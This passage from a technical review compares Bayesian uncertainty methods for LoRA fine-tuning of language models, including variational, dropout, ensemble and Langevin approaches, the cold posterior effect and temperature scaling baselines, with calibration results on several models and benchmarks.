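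In the headline result for Llama-2 7B, accuracy rose by 2.8 points and ECE fell by 4.6 points compared with AdamW. Both figures are for predictions from the mean weights, so they don't measure the effect of posterior averaging. *Improving LoRA with Variational Learning* (Cong, Daheim and colleagues, 2025) later repeated the comparison on Llama-3.2-3B and included *BLoB*. The table gives averages over the six datasets.

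| Model and method | Accuracy (%) | ECE (points) | NLL |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Llama-2 7B** | | | |
| AdamW | 76.1 | 21.8 | 2.24 |
| IVON-LoRA, mean weights | 78.9 | 17.2 | 1.60 |
| IVON-LoRA, 10 samples | 77.8 | 10.6 | 1.11 |
| Laplace-LoRA | 75.7 | 7.3 | 0.65 |
| SWAG-LoRA, 10 samples | 77.2 | 8.1 | 0.60 |
| **Llama-3.2-3B** | | | |
| AdamW | 79.5 | 18.7 | 1.74 |
| IVON-LoRA, mean weights | 80.8 | 13.3 | 0.80 |
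| IVON-LoRA, 10 samples | 80.7 | 10.1 | 0.65 |
| *BLoB*, mean weights | 80.1 | 10.9 | 0.65 |
| *BLoB*, 10 samples | 78.4 | 5.4 | 0.52 |

On Llama-2 7B, averaging ten samples increased the total reduction in ECE to 11.2 points but left the gain in accuracy at 1.7. Cong and colleagues describe the averaged predictions as comparable in calibration to Laplace-LoRA and SWAG-LoRA, which is true on some datasets but not on Winogrande. Giving both answers equal probability would produce an NLL of 0.69 on either version of Winogrande. The averaged predictions had an NLL of 2.25 on the small version and 2.16 on the medium version, where they were slightly worse than AdamW at 2.03.

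The results on Llama-3.2-3B show the same pattern as the *BLoB* experiment. For both methods, the mean weights account for almost nine tenths of the reduction in NLL, while averaging contributes between a third and a half of the reduction in ECE. IVON-LoRA was more accurate than *BLoB* but less well calibrated. For these later IVON-LoRA figures, Cong and colleagues also pruned each adapter matrix by setting the 10% of entries with the highest variance to zero. Pruning improved calibration by itself, so not all of the gain comes from the learned distribution.

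A developer can change the width of the distribution at test time without retraining. On Llama-2 7B, Cong and colleagues multiplied the variance by a factor between zero, which gives the mean weights, and one. As the factor rose, NLL generally fell but the error rate generally rose. On Llama-3.2-3B tuned on OpenBookQA, they instead increased the effective sample size, $\lambda$, and tested the model on five college subjects from MMLU. With $\lambda$ at five times its original value, accuracy rose from 41.8% to 42.9%, ECE from 12.0% to 12.1%, and NLL from 1.27 to 1.28.

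These differences are small compared with the uncertainty in accuracy on each subject, which is one or two points. In the same experiment, ordinary fine-tuning had an NLL of 2.16 on these subjects, compared with 1.29 for the mean weights and 1.27 for the ten-sample average. Nearly all of the improvement on unfamiliar questions therefore came from noisy training, and the width of the distribution at test time made little difference. Cong and colleagues also used the samples to vote on written solutions to maths problems, instead of averaging probabilities.

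### Dropout and learned masks

Monte Carlo dropout predates adapters by about five years and is usually the weakest method in these comparisons. Ordinary dropout switches off random units only during training, while the Monte Carlo version also does so at test time and averages the predictions from several masks. Users can interpret the masks as samples from an approximate posterior, but they normally set the dropout rate by hand, so the size of the noise doesn't depend on how strongly the data constrain each part of the adapter.

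In the Llama-2 7B experiment by Cong and colleagues, ten dropout samples lowered average ECE only from 21.8% to 20.2%. On small Winogrande with Qwen2.5-7B, Samplawski and colleagues found no reduction, with an ECE of 20.1% before and 20.2% after. Dropout also multiplies the compute needed for prediction by the number of masks, so it is hard to recommend for calibration here.

DALorRA, the method of Zhang and colleagues, learns the dropout rates and applies them to whole components of the adapter. Its form resembles that of ScalaBL, but with on/off switches in place of Gaussian scale factors:

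$$W = W_0 + \sum_{j=1}^{r} z_j\, b_j a_j, \qquad z_j \in \{0, 1\}$$

Here $b_j$ is a column of $B$, $a_j$ is a row of $A$, and $z_j$ equals 1 with a learned probability. The penalty term keeps that probability close to a chosen prior value. An on/off choice has no gradient, so training replaces it with a smooth approximation between 0 and 1. A rank-8 adapter has only 256 possible masks for each matrix. The method adds 520 parameters to Llama-3.1-8B.

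The headline gains are over ordinary fine-tuning, which had an average ECE of 12.1% across the six datasets, compared with 4.1% for DALorRA. The gain over *BLoB*, which scored 4.7% in the same tests, is much smaller. To check whether learning the probabilities matters, Zhang and colleagues also tried switching off a fixed number of randomly chosen components at each step. This did worse even with the best choice of that number, which varied between datasets. So learning the probabilities appears to be useful mainly because developers don't have to tune this number for each task.

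### Noise that depends on the question

In the methods above, the distribution over weights is the same for every question, although its effect on the prediction varies. *C-LoRA* (2025) and Coscia, Löwe and Welling (2026), in *BaLoRA*, let the noise itself depend on the input. A small network reads the layer's input $x$ and outputs a noise level $\alpha(x)$. In BaLoRA, an entry $a$ of the matrix $A$ then becomes

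$$a + \sqrt{\alpha(x)}\;|a|\;\epsilon$$

so larger entries get proportionally more noise. Since only the first adapter matrix is random, a rank-8 layer needs just eight random numbers per input to reproduce the effect of this noise exactly.

Input-dependent noise resembles a learned rule for when to be less confident. It is not strictly a posterior over weights, because $p(\theta \mid D)$ depends on the training data and can't change from one test question to the next. The learned rule could work well, but the Bayesian argument for averaging doesn't apply to it directly, and nothing guarantees that the noise will grow on questions unlike the training data.

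*C-LoRA* mainly compares its method with *BLoB* and ensembles of adapters. When the model was tuned on OpenBookQA, the method's NLL with ten samples was 1.31 on college chemistry and 1.42 on college physics, compared with 1.35 and 1.46 for *BLoB*. On ARC questions, which are closer to the tuning data, using only the mean weights gave ECEs of 10.1% and 6.4%, close to the 9.8% and 5.7% that *BLoB* reached with ten samples.

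*C-LoRA* also combines the posterior-mean test with temperature scaling. Over six datasets, average ECE was 6.3% for the mean weights and 4.9% for ten samples. Temperature scaling, which fits a single number, lowered the ECE of the mean weights to 4.0%. This was better than ten samples with or without temperature scaling, even though sampling took nine more passes through the network. The method's advantage is also uncertain, since Zhang and colleagues measured an average ECE of 8.9% when they retested it on Llama-3.1-8B.

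BaLoRA's main reported gains are in accuracy. On Llama-3-8B, its best version averaged 86.7% over eight commonsense datasets, compared with 80.8% for LoRA. HiRA, a non-Bayesian adapter, also averaged 86.7%. Coscia and colleagues took the LoRA results from an earlier paper, and the same figures appear in a second comparison that they describe as controlled. Their calibration evidence comes from image classifiers, where ECE differed from LoRA's by at most 0.13 points, so it gives no reason to expect a large benefit for language models.

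### Bayesian-LoRA and the 84% reduction

The most elaborate of these designs is Bayesian-LoRA, in which Lin and colleagues borrow from sparse Gaussian processes. These methods summarise a large set of correlated unknowns with a few "inducing" variables. Each adapter factor gets a small random matrix $U$, with nine rows and nine columns in the main experiments, and two learned matrices expand it to full size:

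$$A = T_r\, U\, T_c + \text{noise}$$

The matrix $B$ has the same structure with its own $U$. A normalising flow, a learned invertible transformation, lets $U$ have a non-Gaussian distribution. Without the flow, ECE on OpenBookQA was about the same (5.8% compared with 5.7%), but accuracy fell from 81.6% to 79.0% and NLL rose from 0.49 to 0.58.

Bayesian-LoRA's headline 84% reduction in ECE is relative to ordinary fine-tuning of Llama-2 7B on small Winogrande, where ECE fell from 30.8% to 4.9%. Temperature scaling reached 12.8% on the same dataset, so the reduction against that baseline is 62%. Temperature scaling also had a better NLL, at 0.68 compared with 0.79 for Bayesian-LoRA. Giving both answers a probability of 50% on every question would score 0.69, so Bayesian-LoRA did worse than that despite its low ECE. A few wrong answers given with extreme confidence could explain this, since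 they add heavily to NLL but little to ECE.

Lin and colleagues also trained with label smoothing, which moves a little of the target probability from the right answer to the others and by itself discourages extreme confidence. The baselines may have been trained without it, since their results for ordinary fine-tuning, temperature scaling and *BLoB* largely match figures from the earlier papers. Smoothing may therefore account for part of the gain.

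One of the paper's checks suggests that smoothing does not account for all of the improvement in calibration. With the noise reduced almost to zero and the flow removed, ECE on OpenBookQA returned to 9.8%, the same as for ordinary fine-tuning, compared with 5.7% for the full method. If that run also used smoothing, the improvement there came from the learned distribution. The check does not separate the effect of noisy training from that of averaging, because removing the noise removes both.

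The 76% reduction in NLL comes from a different task and model. Lin and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on mathematics problems and scored its step-by-step reasoning. NLL fell from 2.17 with ordinary fine-tuning to 0.51, compared with 0.81 for Laplace-LoRA. Their largest model was Qwen3-30B-A3B, which has 30 billion parameters but uses only about 3 billion for each token. On that model, NLL fell 34%, from 1.10 to 0.72, and ECE fell 29%, from 9.0% to 6.3%.

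## Ensembles, Langevin sampling and the choice of posterior

*BLoB* and IVON-LoRA each learn one Gaussian around one set of weights. Adapters trained from different random starts usually end up with different weights, and they may disagree on questions where adding noise to any one of them would barely change its predictions. A deep ensemble trains several adapters separately and averages their predictions. Langevin sampling adds noise to the training steps so that the weights keep moving around the posterior. Both can in principle cover several good solutions, while a Gaussian covers one. But adapter ensembles often do worse than a single Gaussian, and the textbook posterior is often not the best distribution to average over.

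### In what sense an ensemble approximates a posterior

Balabanov and Linander (2024), in *Uncertainty quantification in fine-tuned LLMs using LoRA ensembles*, treat an ensemble as a variational distribution made of $M$ sharp peaks, one at the weights of each member. If the peaks all have the same tiny width and don't overlap, the evidence lower bound becomes, up to a constant,

$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{k=1}^{M}\Big[\log p(D \mid \omega_k) - \frac{\lambda}{2}\|\omega_k - \omega_0\|^2\Big]$$

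where $\omega_k$ holds the full weights of member $k$, $\omega_0$ holds the pretrained weights, and $\lambda$ is the precision of a prior centred on them. For an adapter, $\omega_k - \omega_0$ is just the product $B_k A_k$. Each term in the sum involves only one member, and it is the ordinary training objective with a penalty on the size of the correction. Training the members separately therefore maximises the bound.

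An ensemble approximates the posterior average only in a rather weak sense. Nothing in the sum makes the members differ, so any disagreement comes from the random starting values and the order of the training data. The number of members in a region also need not be proportional to the region's posterior probability. If a wide region holds 90% of the probability and a narrow one holds 10%, but one training run ends in each, the ensemble gives them equal weight.

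### Results with adapter ensembles

Wang, Aitchison and Rudolph (2023), in *LoRA Ensembles for Large Language Model Fine-Tuning*, trained five adapters on Meta's LLaMA-13b, with 20 passes through each training set. Each adapter takes up only 30 megabytes, compared with 25 gigabytes for the model, so storing five was easy. The table gives their results for the average of the five adapters, apparently without the stronger regularisation they also tried.

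| Dataset | Training questions | Accuracy (%) | ECE (points) | NLL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | 8,741 | 83 | 6 | 0.58 |
| OpenBookQA | 4,957 | 85 | 7 | 0.58 |
| ARC-Easy | 2,249 | 86 | 9 | 0.92 |
| ARC-Challenge | 1,119 | 69 | 19 | 1.46 |
| MMLU social sciences | 397 | 60 | 28 | 2.72 |
| MMLU STEM | 411 | 41 | 40 | 4.04 |

On the three smallest training sets, the ensemble did worse than giving four options equal probability, which would score an NLL of 1.39. Averaging improved on single adapters in most of the settings that Wang and colleagues tried, but it did not stop the NLL from rising during training. They were able to stop the rise with very strong weight decay on the matrix $B$, set between 100 and 1,000 instead of the usual 0.01. Combining this weight decay with averaging gave the best NLL, usually with some loss of accuracy.

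They also tested where the disagreement between members comes from by varying only the starting values or only the order of the data on CommonsenseQA. Either was enough to make an ensemble useful, and the order of the data contributed more. But when they stopped training very early, or strongly penalised departures from the pretrained model's predictions, the benefit of averaging could vanish because the members stayed too similar.

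Balabanov and Linander trained five adapters on Mistral-7B. On CommonsenseQA, the loss of single adapters began to rise after a couple of passes through the training data, and averaging the five clearly reduced the rise. On two MMLU subsets with little training data, averaging made no significant difference. They suggest that those adapters overfitted before they had learned anything general. After tuning on MMLU's STEM questions, the adapters disagreed more, as measured by mutual information, on held-out STEM questions than on questions from the other two datasets. The AUROC for detecting unfamiliar questions by mutual information therefore fell below 0.5, which is worse than chance. The disagreement seems to have depended more on how difficult the questions were than on how unfamiliar they were.

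The most favorable results come mainly from images. Mühlematter and colleagues compared their 16 adapters with 16 fully fine-tuned copies of the same network. On the skin lesion photographs, the adapters were more accurate (88.0% against 85.8%) and better calibrated, with an ECE of 3.7% against 10.5%. They also disagreed with one another more often. The fully fine-tuned copies start from the same pretrained weights and stay close to them, whereas each adapter starts from its own random matrix $A$. The main directions that the adapters add are nearly orthogonal.

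Their one language experiment used BERT, a much smaller and older model, to classify the sentiment of film reviews. The adapter ensemble beat Laplace-LoRA on accuracy, NLL and Brier score, but Laplace-LoRA had a slightly lower ECE. The ensemble also made predictions more than ten times faster, because it needs no gradients.

### Why one Gaussian often beats several adapters

With larger language models, averaging around one solution often beats averaging several separate ones. In Yang and colleagues' tests on small Winogrande, an ensemble of three adapters had about four times the NLL of Laplace-LoRA. Dold and colleagues call such results surprising, because the reverse is usually true elsewhere in deep learning.

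The way the members were trained probably explains much of this. Averaging reduces overconfidence only where the members disagree, and adapters trained for 30 passes over 640 questions can be almost certain of the same wrong answers. They also share one pretrained backbone, which limits how much they can differ. Laplace-LoRA directly lowers the confidence of an overtrained adapter, and *BLoB* trains with noise that makes the adapter less overconfident. So these comparisons measure how well each method handles overtraining as much as they measure the effect of using several regions of weights instead of one.

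Dold and colleagues tested this on Qwen2.5-7B with better-trained members, using a different learning-rate schedule and stopping training early based on held-out questions. Their single adapters had an average ECE of 5.3%, about half the 10.1% that ordinary fine-tuning had in the ScalaBL experiments on the same model and datasets. The table averages their results over the six usual datasets and includes two of the curves they built between adapters.

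| Method | Accuracy (%) | ECE (points) | NLL | Mutual information (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One adapter | 87.5 | 5.3 | 0.345 | 0 |
| *BLoB* | 88.3 | 3.4 | 0.277 | not given |
| Ensemble of 3 | 88.3 | 3.8 | 0.302 | 0.024 |
| Ensemble of 9 | 88.8 | 3.4 | 0.287 | 0.035 |
| Curve through 5 adapters | 88.8 | 3.2 | 0.283 | 0.058 |
| Curve through 9 adapters | 88.9 | 3.3 | 0.282 | 0.075 |

Most of the puzzle disappears when the ensemble's members are well trained. An ensemble of nine adapters matches *BLoB* in ECE and is half a point more accurate. *BLoB* still has the lower NLL on five of the six datasets, though mostly by small margins, and it needs only one training run. These results are not evidence that covering several solutions gives a large advantage in calibration.

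### Low-loss curves between adapters

An ensemble does not cover the weights between its members. To explore them, Dold and colleagues first measured the training loss along a straight line from one trained adapter to another. The loss rose to a peak, called a loss barrier, about halfway between them.

Part of the barrier may come from the form of the adapter. Halfway between adapters $(A_1, B_1)$ and $(A_2, B_2)$, the correction to the frozen weights is

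$$\tfrac{1}{4}(B_1 + B_2)(A_1 + A_2) = \tfrac{1}{4}\big(B_1A_1 + B_2A_2\big) + \tfrac{1}{4}\big(B_1A_2 + B_2A_1\big)$$

The first part is only half the average of the two trained corrections. The rest combines matrices that were never trained to work together.

A curved path can avoid the barrier. In its simplest form, LoRA-Curve joins adapters $\theta_0$ and $\theta_2$ by way of a third point $\theta_1$, called a handle, which bends the path:

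$$\zeta(t) = (1-t)^2\,\theta_0 + 2t(1-t)\,\theta_1 + t^2\,\theta_2, \qquad 0 \le t \le 1$$

The two adapters stay fixed. Each training step picks a random $t$, computes the loss with the weights $\zeta(t)$ and adjusts the handle to reduce that loss. Several of these curves can be joined end to end to pass through any number of adapters. The curves had much lower barriers than the straight lines. Training all the points together, including the ends, made the path even smoother on the training data, but the improvement did not consistently carry over to test questions.

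Predictions along the curves also varied more than the ensemble's. With nine adapters, average mutual information was 0.075 nats along the curve and 0.035 for the ensemble. But NLL improved by only 0.005, and the curve needed 49 passes through the network for each question, while the ensemble needed nine. Dold and colleagues also tried to increase disagreement by pushing the handles apart in weight space, but the results were inconsistent because distance between weights was a poor guide to differences in predictions. Directly rewarding differences in predictions worked better, raising mutual information without harming NLL.

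Likelihood weights did worse than equal ones along the curve because tiny differences in training loss are enough to make one point dominate the average. With 1,000 training questions, a point whose average loss is 0.01 nats lower than another's gets $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, times the weight. Dold and colleagues found that performance with these weights fell back to about that of a single adapter.

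### Langevin sampling

Langevin methods don't assume any shape for the posterior. Let $V(\theta)$ be minus the log of the posterior, without its constant. Each step moves the weights down the gradient and adds Gaussian noise:

$$\theta_{k+1} = \theta_k - h\,\nabla V(\theta_k) + \sqrt{2h}\;Z_k, \qquad Z_k \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I)$$

where $h$ is the step size. Without the last term, this is ordinary gradient descent. For a single weight with $V = c\theta^2/2$, the pull towards zero and the noise balance at a variance of

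$$\frac{1}{c\,(1 - hc/2)}$$

As the step size shrinks, this approaches $1/c$, the variance of the true posterior. Only one size of noise gives this limit, because doubling the noise's standard deviation would quadruple the variance.

The stochastic gradient version estimates $\nabla V$ from a few examples. If the estimate has variance $\sigma^2$, it adds $h^2\sigma^2$ to the variance of each step, while the deliberate noise adds $2h$. With small enough steps the estimation error becomes negligible, but the sampler then needs more steps to explore the posterior.

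Sahin, Kaya and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Langevin Sampling under State-Dependent Heavy-Tailed Noise*, study what happens when the error in estimating the gradient is occasionally very large. They fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on OpenBookQA and compared gradients from four questions with the gradient over the whole training set. The errors had a long tail, and they were larger when the weights were further from their final values. The histogram of errors resembled one from a distribution with infinite variance, but no finite sample can establish that the variance is infinite. The main fit also ended at the edge of the range they allowed.

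The remedy prevents one extreme example from moving the weights too far. It computes the gradients of four examples separately and finds the geometric median of three, the point with the smallest total distance to them. It then adds the difference between the fourth gradient and this median, shortened if it is too long.

They prove that an idealised version of the method converges, but in a limited sense. Their measure of error, the Fisher information, can be small even when the samples give the wrong share of probability to well-separated regions. The proof therefore doesn't guarantee that the samples cover several regions in the right proportions, which was the main reason to prefer sampling to a Gaussian. The version they ran on language models also uses the AdamW optimiser, which the proof doesn't cover.

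The experiments averaged ten predictions for each method. Sahin and colleagues used only the yes-or-no questions from SLAKE, a set of questions about medical images, with a version of Qwen3-4B that accepts images. Each cell gives accuracy (%), ECE (percentage points) and NLL.

| Method | OpenBookQA | SLAKE |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 91.4 / 7.0 / 0.62 | 89.2 / 10.3 / 1.07 |
| Ensemble | 91.6 / 5.8 / 0.46 | 90.0 / 8.4 / 0.66 |
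| *BLoB* | 90.8 / 2.8 / 0.30 | 88.9 / 2.1 / 0.24 |
| Ordinary Langevin | 86.7 / 4.5 / 0.37 | 89.9 / 5.9 / 0.29 |
| Robust Langevin | 92.1 / 3.0 / 0.26 | 90.6 / 5.1 / 0.25 |

The robust method had the best accuracy on both datasets and the best NLL on OpenBookQA, while *BLoB* was better calibrated on both. The plain ensemble again did much worse than the single Gaussian.

Langevin noise probably had little to do with the result. Sahin and colleagues multiplied the noise by a factor chosen on validation questions, which for OpenBookQA was three millionths. At the highest learning rate, 0.0001, each step adds noise with a standard deviation of about 4 × 10⁻⁸ to each weight. Over all 5,000 steps, the standard deviation grows to at most 3 × 10⁻⁶, about a thirtieth of the change one full-sized AdamW step can make. They also took only the final weights from each of ten separate runs, so the method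 is in effect an ensemble of ten adapters trained with the robust gradient estimate.

That estimate is therefore the most likely source of the gain over the plain ensemble. Late in fine-tuning, most training questions have tiny gradients, but a few that the model still gets wrong have large ones. Limiting the influence of those few may keep the adapter from memorising them, which is one way adapters become overconfident. The experiments don't test this explanation separately.

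### The cold posterior effect

A noise factor that small is an extreme case of a common adjustment. Posterior temperature $T$ changes the width of the distribution over weights:

$$p_T(\theta \mid D) \propto \big[p(D \mid \theta)\,p(\theta)\big]^{1/T}$$

The standard posterior has $T=1$. At $T=0.1$ the posterior's variance is ten times smaller, as if the training set contained ten copies of every example and the prior were narrower too. At $T=0$ only the most probable weights remain.

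In *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?*, Wenzel, Roth and colleagues (2020) sampled from posteriors at many temperatures with a careful form of Langevin dynamics. They used a 20-layer image classifier on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and a recurrent network on film reviews. At $T=1$, the averaged predictions were worse than those of a single network trained in the ordinary way. Lowering the temperature improved them, which is known as the cold posterior effect. For images, temperatures below 0.1 raised accuracy and lowered NLL, Brier score and ECE, and even $T=0.0001$ beat both $T=1$ and the single network. For film reviews, the best range was about 0.01 to 0.2.

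Earlier researchers had cooled their posteriors without drawing much attention to it. Wenzel and colleagues list four sampling papers that used temperatures below 1, two of them at first by accident, and several variational papers that reduced the weight on the penalty for departing from the prior. They knew of no published work in which Bayesian deep learning performed well at $T=1$.

If the theory guarantees that the posterior predictive distribution is best, something in the model or the sampling must be wrong. Wenzel and colleagues tested their sampler on artificial data generated from the prior, for which the model is correct by construction, and found that the best temperature was 1. This suggests that the sampler worked and that the problem was how the model describes real data, although a sampler that works on a small artificial problem can still fail on a large one.

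### Explanations for the effect

Izmailov and colleagues replied using Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which takes far more computation and which they ran on 512 chips. It uses the gradient over the whole training set, so it has no minibatch error. Cheng, Odgers and Fortuin report in *Prior Choice and the Cold Posterior Effect in Practical Bayesian Neural Networks* (2026) that Izmailov and colleagues traced the effect in their experiments largely to data augmentation, which means training on randomly cropped and flipped copies of each image. A likelihood that counts each image once ignores these copies, so giving the data some extra weight may be reasonable. But Cheng and colleagues also cite work in which the effect persisted after experimenters properly included augmentation in the Bayesian model. Cropping also has no obvious counterpart in the multiple-choice questions used to tune adapters.

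The way people build datasets may matter more for language. Suppose a dataset includes only questions on which three independent labellers agreed. Each label then represents three judgements but enters the likelihood only once. Raising the likelihood to the third power would correct this, and has much the same effect as cooling the posterior. Exam questions with one clear answer are also less ambiguous than an ordinary likelihood allows for.

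Another explanation is that the textbook posterior, at $T=1$, underfits. Lowering $T$ always makes samples fit the training data and prior more closely on average. If this also improves test predictions, the samples at $T=1$ were not fitting closely enough. Under the Laplace approximation, each direction that the data constrain strongly raises a typical sample's total training loss by about $T/2$ nats. The 640 two-choice questions in small Winogrande constrain at most 640 directions, so at $T=1$ the total loss could rise by up to 320 nats, or half a nat per question. That is a lot, since giving both answers equal probability results in a loss of only 0.69 nats per question. At $T=0.1$ the limit is 0.05 nats per question.

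A crude approximation to the posterior can also make cooling helpful, even though such approximations are often too narrow. In the earlier example of two weights with a correlation of 0.9, the best independent Gaussian gave each weight a variance of 0.19 instead of 1. Suppose a prediction depends on the difference between the weights, which the data determine well. The true variance of that difference is 0.2, but the independent Gaussian gives 0.38, which is too wide. Halving the temperature would reduce it to 0.19, close to the true value. Cheng and colleagues cite a recent analysis that found variational methods being too narrow for individual weights while too wide for predictions.

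Cheng and colleagues compared seven approximate methods on three image datasets, without augmentation, at temperatures from 1 down to one ten-millionth. The cold posterior effect was pronounced for the two variational methods, Bayes by Backprop and IVON. It varied for the Laplace approximation and was weakest for ensembles whose members are pushed apart in weight space. These ensembles and related methods also gave the best predictions overall, while the variational methods did worst even at their best temperatures. In the adapter results, by contrast, a variational Gaussian often beats an ensemble. Cheng and colleagues trained their networks from scratch, so the ensemble members had no common backbone.

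### Does the prior matter?

Cheng and colleagues repeated every test with a Gaussian prior and three heavier-tailed priors, which allow occasional large weights. The choice of prior made almost no difference to accuracy, calibration or the best temperature. An earlier study they cite found that heavy-tailed priors improved predictions and weakened the cold posterior effect, but it used computationally intensive sampling. A better prior may have little influence once a crude approximation has distorted the posterior.

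They varied the shape of the prior but kept its width fixed, and width matters for adapters. Stronger weight decay corresponds to a narrower Gaussian prior. Wang and colleagues found that the usual weight decay barely reduced overconfidence, while weight decay at least 10,000 times stronger stopped the NLL from climbing. Balabanov and Linander tried four prior widths and needed a narrower prior for the MMLU subsets than for CommonsenseQA. Sahin and colleagues saw no meaningful change when they added a Gaussian prior, so they left it out. Their other settings may already have limited overfitting.

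### What tuning does to the Bayesian claim

Most of these methods have a number that controls how far the weights may spread, and developers usually tune it. In variational inference, the number is often a weight $\kappa$ on the penalty for departing from the prior:

$$\mathbb{E}_q[\log p(D \mid \theta)] - \kappa\,\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p) = \kappa\Big(\mathbb{E}_q\big[\log p(D \mid \theta)^{1/\kappa}\big] - \mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)\Big)$$

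The bracket on the right is an evidence lower bound with the likelihood raised to the power $1/\kappa$, so setting $\kappa$ to 0.1 counts every training example ten times. In IVON-LoRA, setting the effective sample size above the actual number of training examples has a similar effect.

The noise factor in the Langevin experiments can also be converted into a temperature. With plain gradient steps on the average loss over $n$ examples, multiplying the noise by $\gamma$ gives $T = n\gamma^2$. The textbook posterior has $T=1$, so it requires $\gamma = 1/\sqrt{n}$, which is 0.014 for the 4,957 training questions in OpenBookQA. Sahin and colleagues chose a value that corresponds to a temperature of about $4 \times 10^{-8}$. AdamW rescales the gradients, so the conversion is rough, but the distribution is clearly far from $T=1$.

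Using held-out questions to choose the prior's width still gives the posterior for some prior, although no one fixed that prior before seeing any data. Changing the temperature or the penalty weight departs further from standard Bayesian inference, because it changes how much evidence each training example provides.

A developer can still use an average over a tuned set of weights if it has a lower NLL on new questions, whatever its justification. Cheng and colleagues recommend choosing the approximation and tuning its temperature on validation data before working on priors. But we can't conclude from such a result that Bayes' rule gives the right weights to average, because the choice of weights depended heavily on the validation data. At very low temperatures, the method is close to an ordinary ensemble, and Jensen's inequality explains its advantage over its members without reference to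 a posterior.

The best width also depends on the score. In the IVON-LoRA tests, a wider distribution generally improved NLL but lowered accuracy. So although Bayes' rule specifies only one posterior, a developer who tunes for accuracy would choose a narrower (colder) one than a developer who tunes for NLL.

A stronger test of the Bayesian claim would be to set the posterior's width without held-out answers and check whether calibration is still good. Laplace-LoRA comes closest, because it can set the prior's precision using the model evidence. This worked well on Llama-2 7B but added too much noise for Mistral-7B on ARC-Easy.

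## Comparison with temperature scaling and other cheap corrections

Temperature scaling fits a single number and adds almost no compute to each prediction. Averaging ten posterior samples takes about ten times as much compute per prediction. To justify the extra compute, averaging has to beat a fine-tuned model with a fitted temperature, which is harder than beating fine-tuning alone.

In the broadest comparison of this kind, *Bayesian Adaptation Gym*, Samplawski and colleagues reran nine methods with shared code. They used Alibaba's Qwen3 models, which have 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, and its Qwen3-VL models, which also accept images and have 2 to 8 billion. They trained most models for 5,000 steps, with four questions per step. The sampling methods averaged ten predictions, and each result is the mean of four training runs. Some of these researchers also developed ScalaBL, so the retest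 is independent only for the other methods. They copied each method's settings from its original code, and those settings may not suit the newer models.

### Headroom

A dataset has headroom if fine-tuning makes the model much better at it. The table shows models with 8 billion parameters before and after ordinary fine-tuning.

| Dataset | Accuracy before (%) | Accuracy after (%) | NLL before | NLL after |
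|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 91.2 | 91.8 | 0.95 | 0.83 |
| Small Winogrande | 51.1 | 76.0 | 1.66 | 2.61 |
| Circuit Logic | 38.7 | 84.2 | 2.01 | 0.29 |
| SLAKE | 78.9 | 89.2 | 0.78 | 0.98 |
| SymbolicRegressionQA | 67.3 | 96.6 | 1.92 | 0.09 |
| MathVerse | 50.2 | 51.3 | 1.75 | 4.76 |

On ARC-Challenge, fine-tuning adds 0.6 points of accuracy, though another table in the same paper gives 91.2% after fine-tuning, which would mean no gain. The model already answered most of the questions correctly before fine-tuning. ARC-Easy, OpenBookQA and BoolQ also leave little room for improvement, so four of the six datasets in the standard protocol mostly measure how well a method recalibrates a model that has learned little from the training data.

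Samplawski and colleagues therefore added tasks with more to learn. In Circuit Logic, the model works out whether a drawn logic circuit outputs true or false. In SymbolicRegressionQA, it sees a plotted curve and picks which of four formulas produced it. By contrast, training on the 1,465 training questions in MathVerse, a set of maths problems with diagrams, makes the model overconfident and teaches it almost nothing.

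### OpenBookQA and ARC

The table gives NLL on OpenBookQA at each model size.

| Parameters | Ordinary fine-tuning | Temperature scaling | *BLoB* | Training-Free Bayesianization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 1.21 | 0.78 | 0.74 | 0.91 |
| 1.7 billion | 0.64 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.54 |
| 4 billion | 0.61 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.43 |
| 8 billion | 0.35 | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.27 |
| 14 billion | 0.28 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.19 |

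At every model size above the smallest, temperature scaling and *BLoB* are within 0.004 nats of each other. Training-Free Bayesianization has a slightly worse NLL throughout, although its ECE is close to theirs in the larger models. At 14 billion parameters, only ScalaBL and an ensemble of ten adapters are clearly better than temperature scaling, and both score 0.13.

On ARC-Challenge, *BLoB* had a lower NLL than temperature scaling in models of up to 8 billion parameters, by 0.16 nats in the smallest model and 0.02 at 8 billion. At 14 billion, temperature scaling had the lower NLL, 0.22 against 0.26. Laplace-LoRA did badly on the ARC datasets. With Qwen3-8B, it raised the ECE on ARC-Challenge from 7.9% to 42.9%, mostly by making the model underconfident, as it also did with Mistral-7B on ARC-Easy.

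Sahin and colleagues later reran the nine methods on 4-billion-parameter models, using the benchmark's code. On OpenBookQA, temperature scaling had an NLL of 0.293 and *BLoB* 0.299. On the yes-or-no medical questions in SLAKE, where there is more room for improvement, *BLoB* did better, with 0.242 against 0.278 for temperature scaling. In the original benchmark, *BLoB* also did better at this size, but by less, and there was no gap with the 8-billion-parameter model.

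### Small training sets

Winogrande has nested training sets of different sizes, so we can use it to test whether posterior averaging helps most when training data are scarce. These are the NLLs for Qwen3-8B.

| Training questions | Passes through the data | Ordinary fine-tuning | Temperature scaling | *BLoB* | ScalaBL | Laplace-LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 160 | 125 | 3.03 | 0.64 | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.65 |
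| 640 | 31 | 2.61 | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.65 | 0.61 |
| 2,558 | 8 | 1.42 | 0.52 | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.47 |
| 10,234 | 2 | 0.36 | 0.37 | 0.36 | 0.39 | 0.34 |

Samplawski and colleagues conclude that Bayesian methods are most useful with little training data. This is true relative to ordinary fine-tuning, but temperature scaling has the lowest NLL of all on the two smallest training sets (160 and 640 questions). *BLoB* has a better ECE and Brier score than temperature scaling on these sets, though its ECE is still 12.6% and 10.8%, respectively. None of the methods does well at these sizes, since each would have had a lower NLL by giving every answer a confidence equal to its overall accuracy.

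The posterior methods have their clearest advantage over temperature scaling with 2,558 questions. With a constant confidence, *BLoB* would have an NLL of 0.46 and ScalaBL 0.50. Both do better than that, so their confidence carries information about which answers are right. Temperature scaling has an NLL of 0.52, worse than the 0.48 it would have with a constant confidence. The benchmark doesn't report results for *BLoB*'s mean weights alone, so this advantage may come more from training with noise than from averaging.

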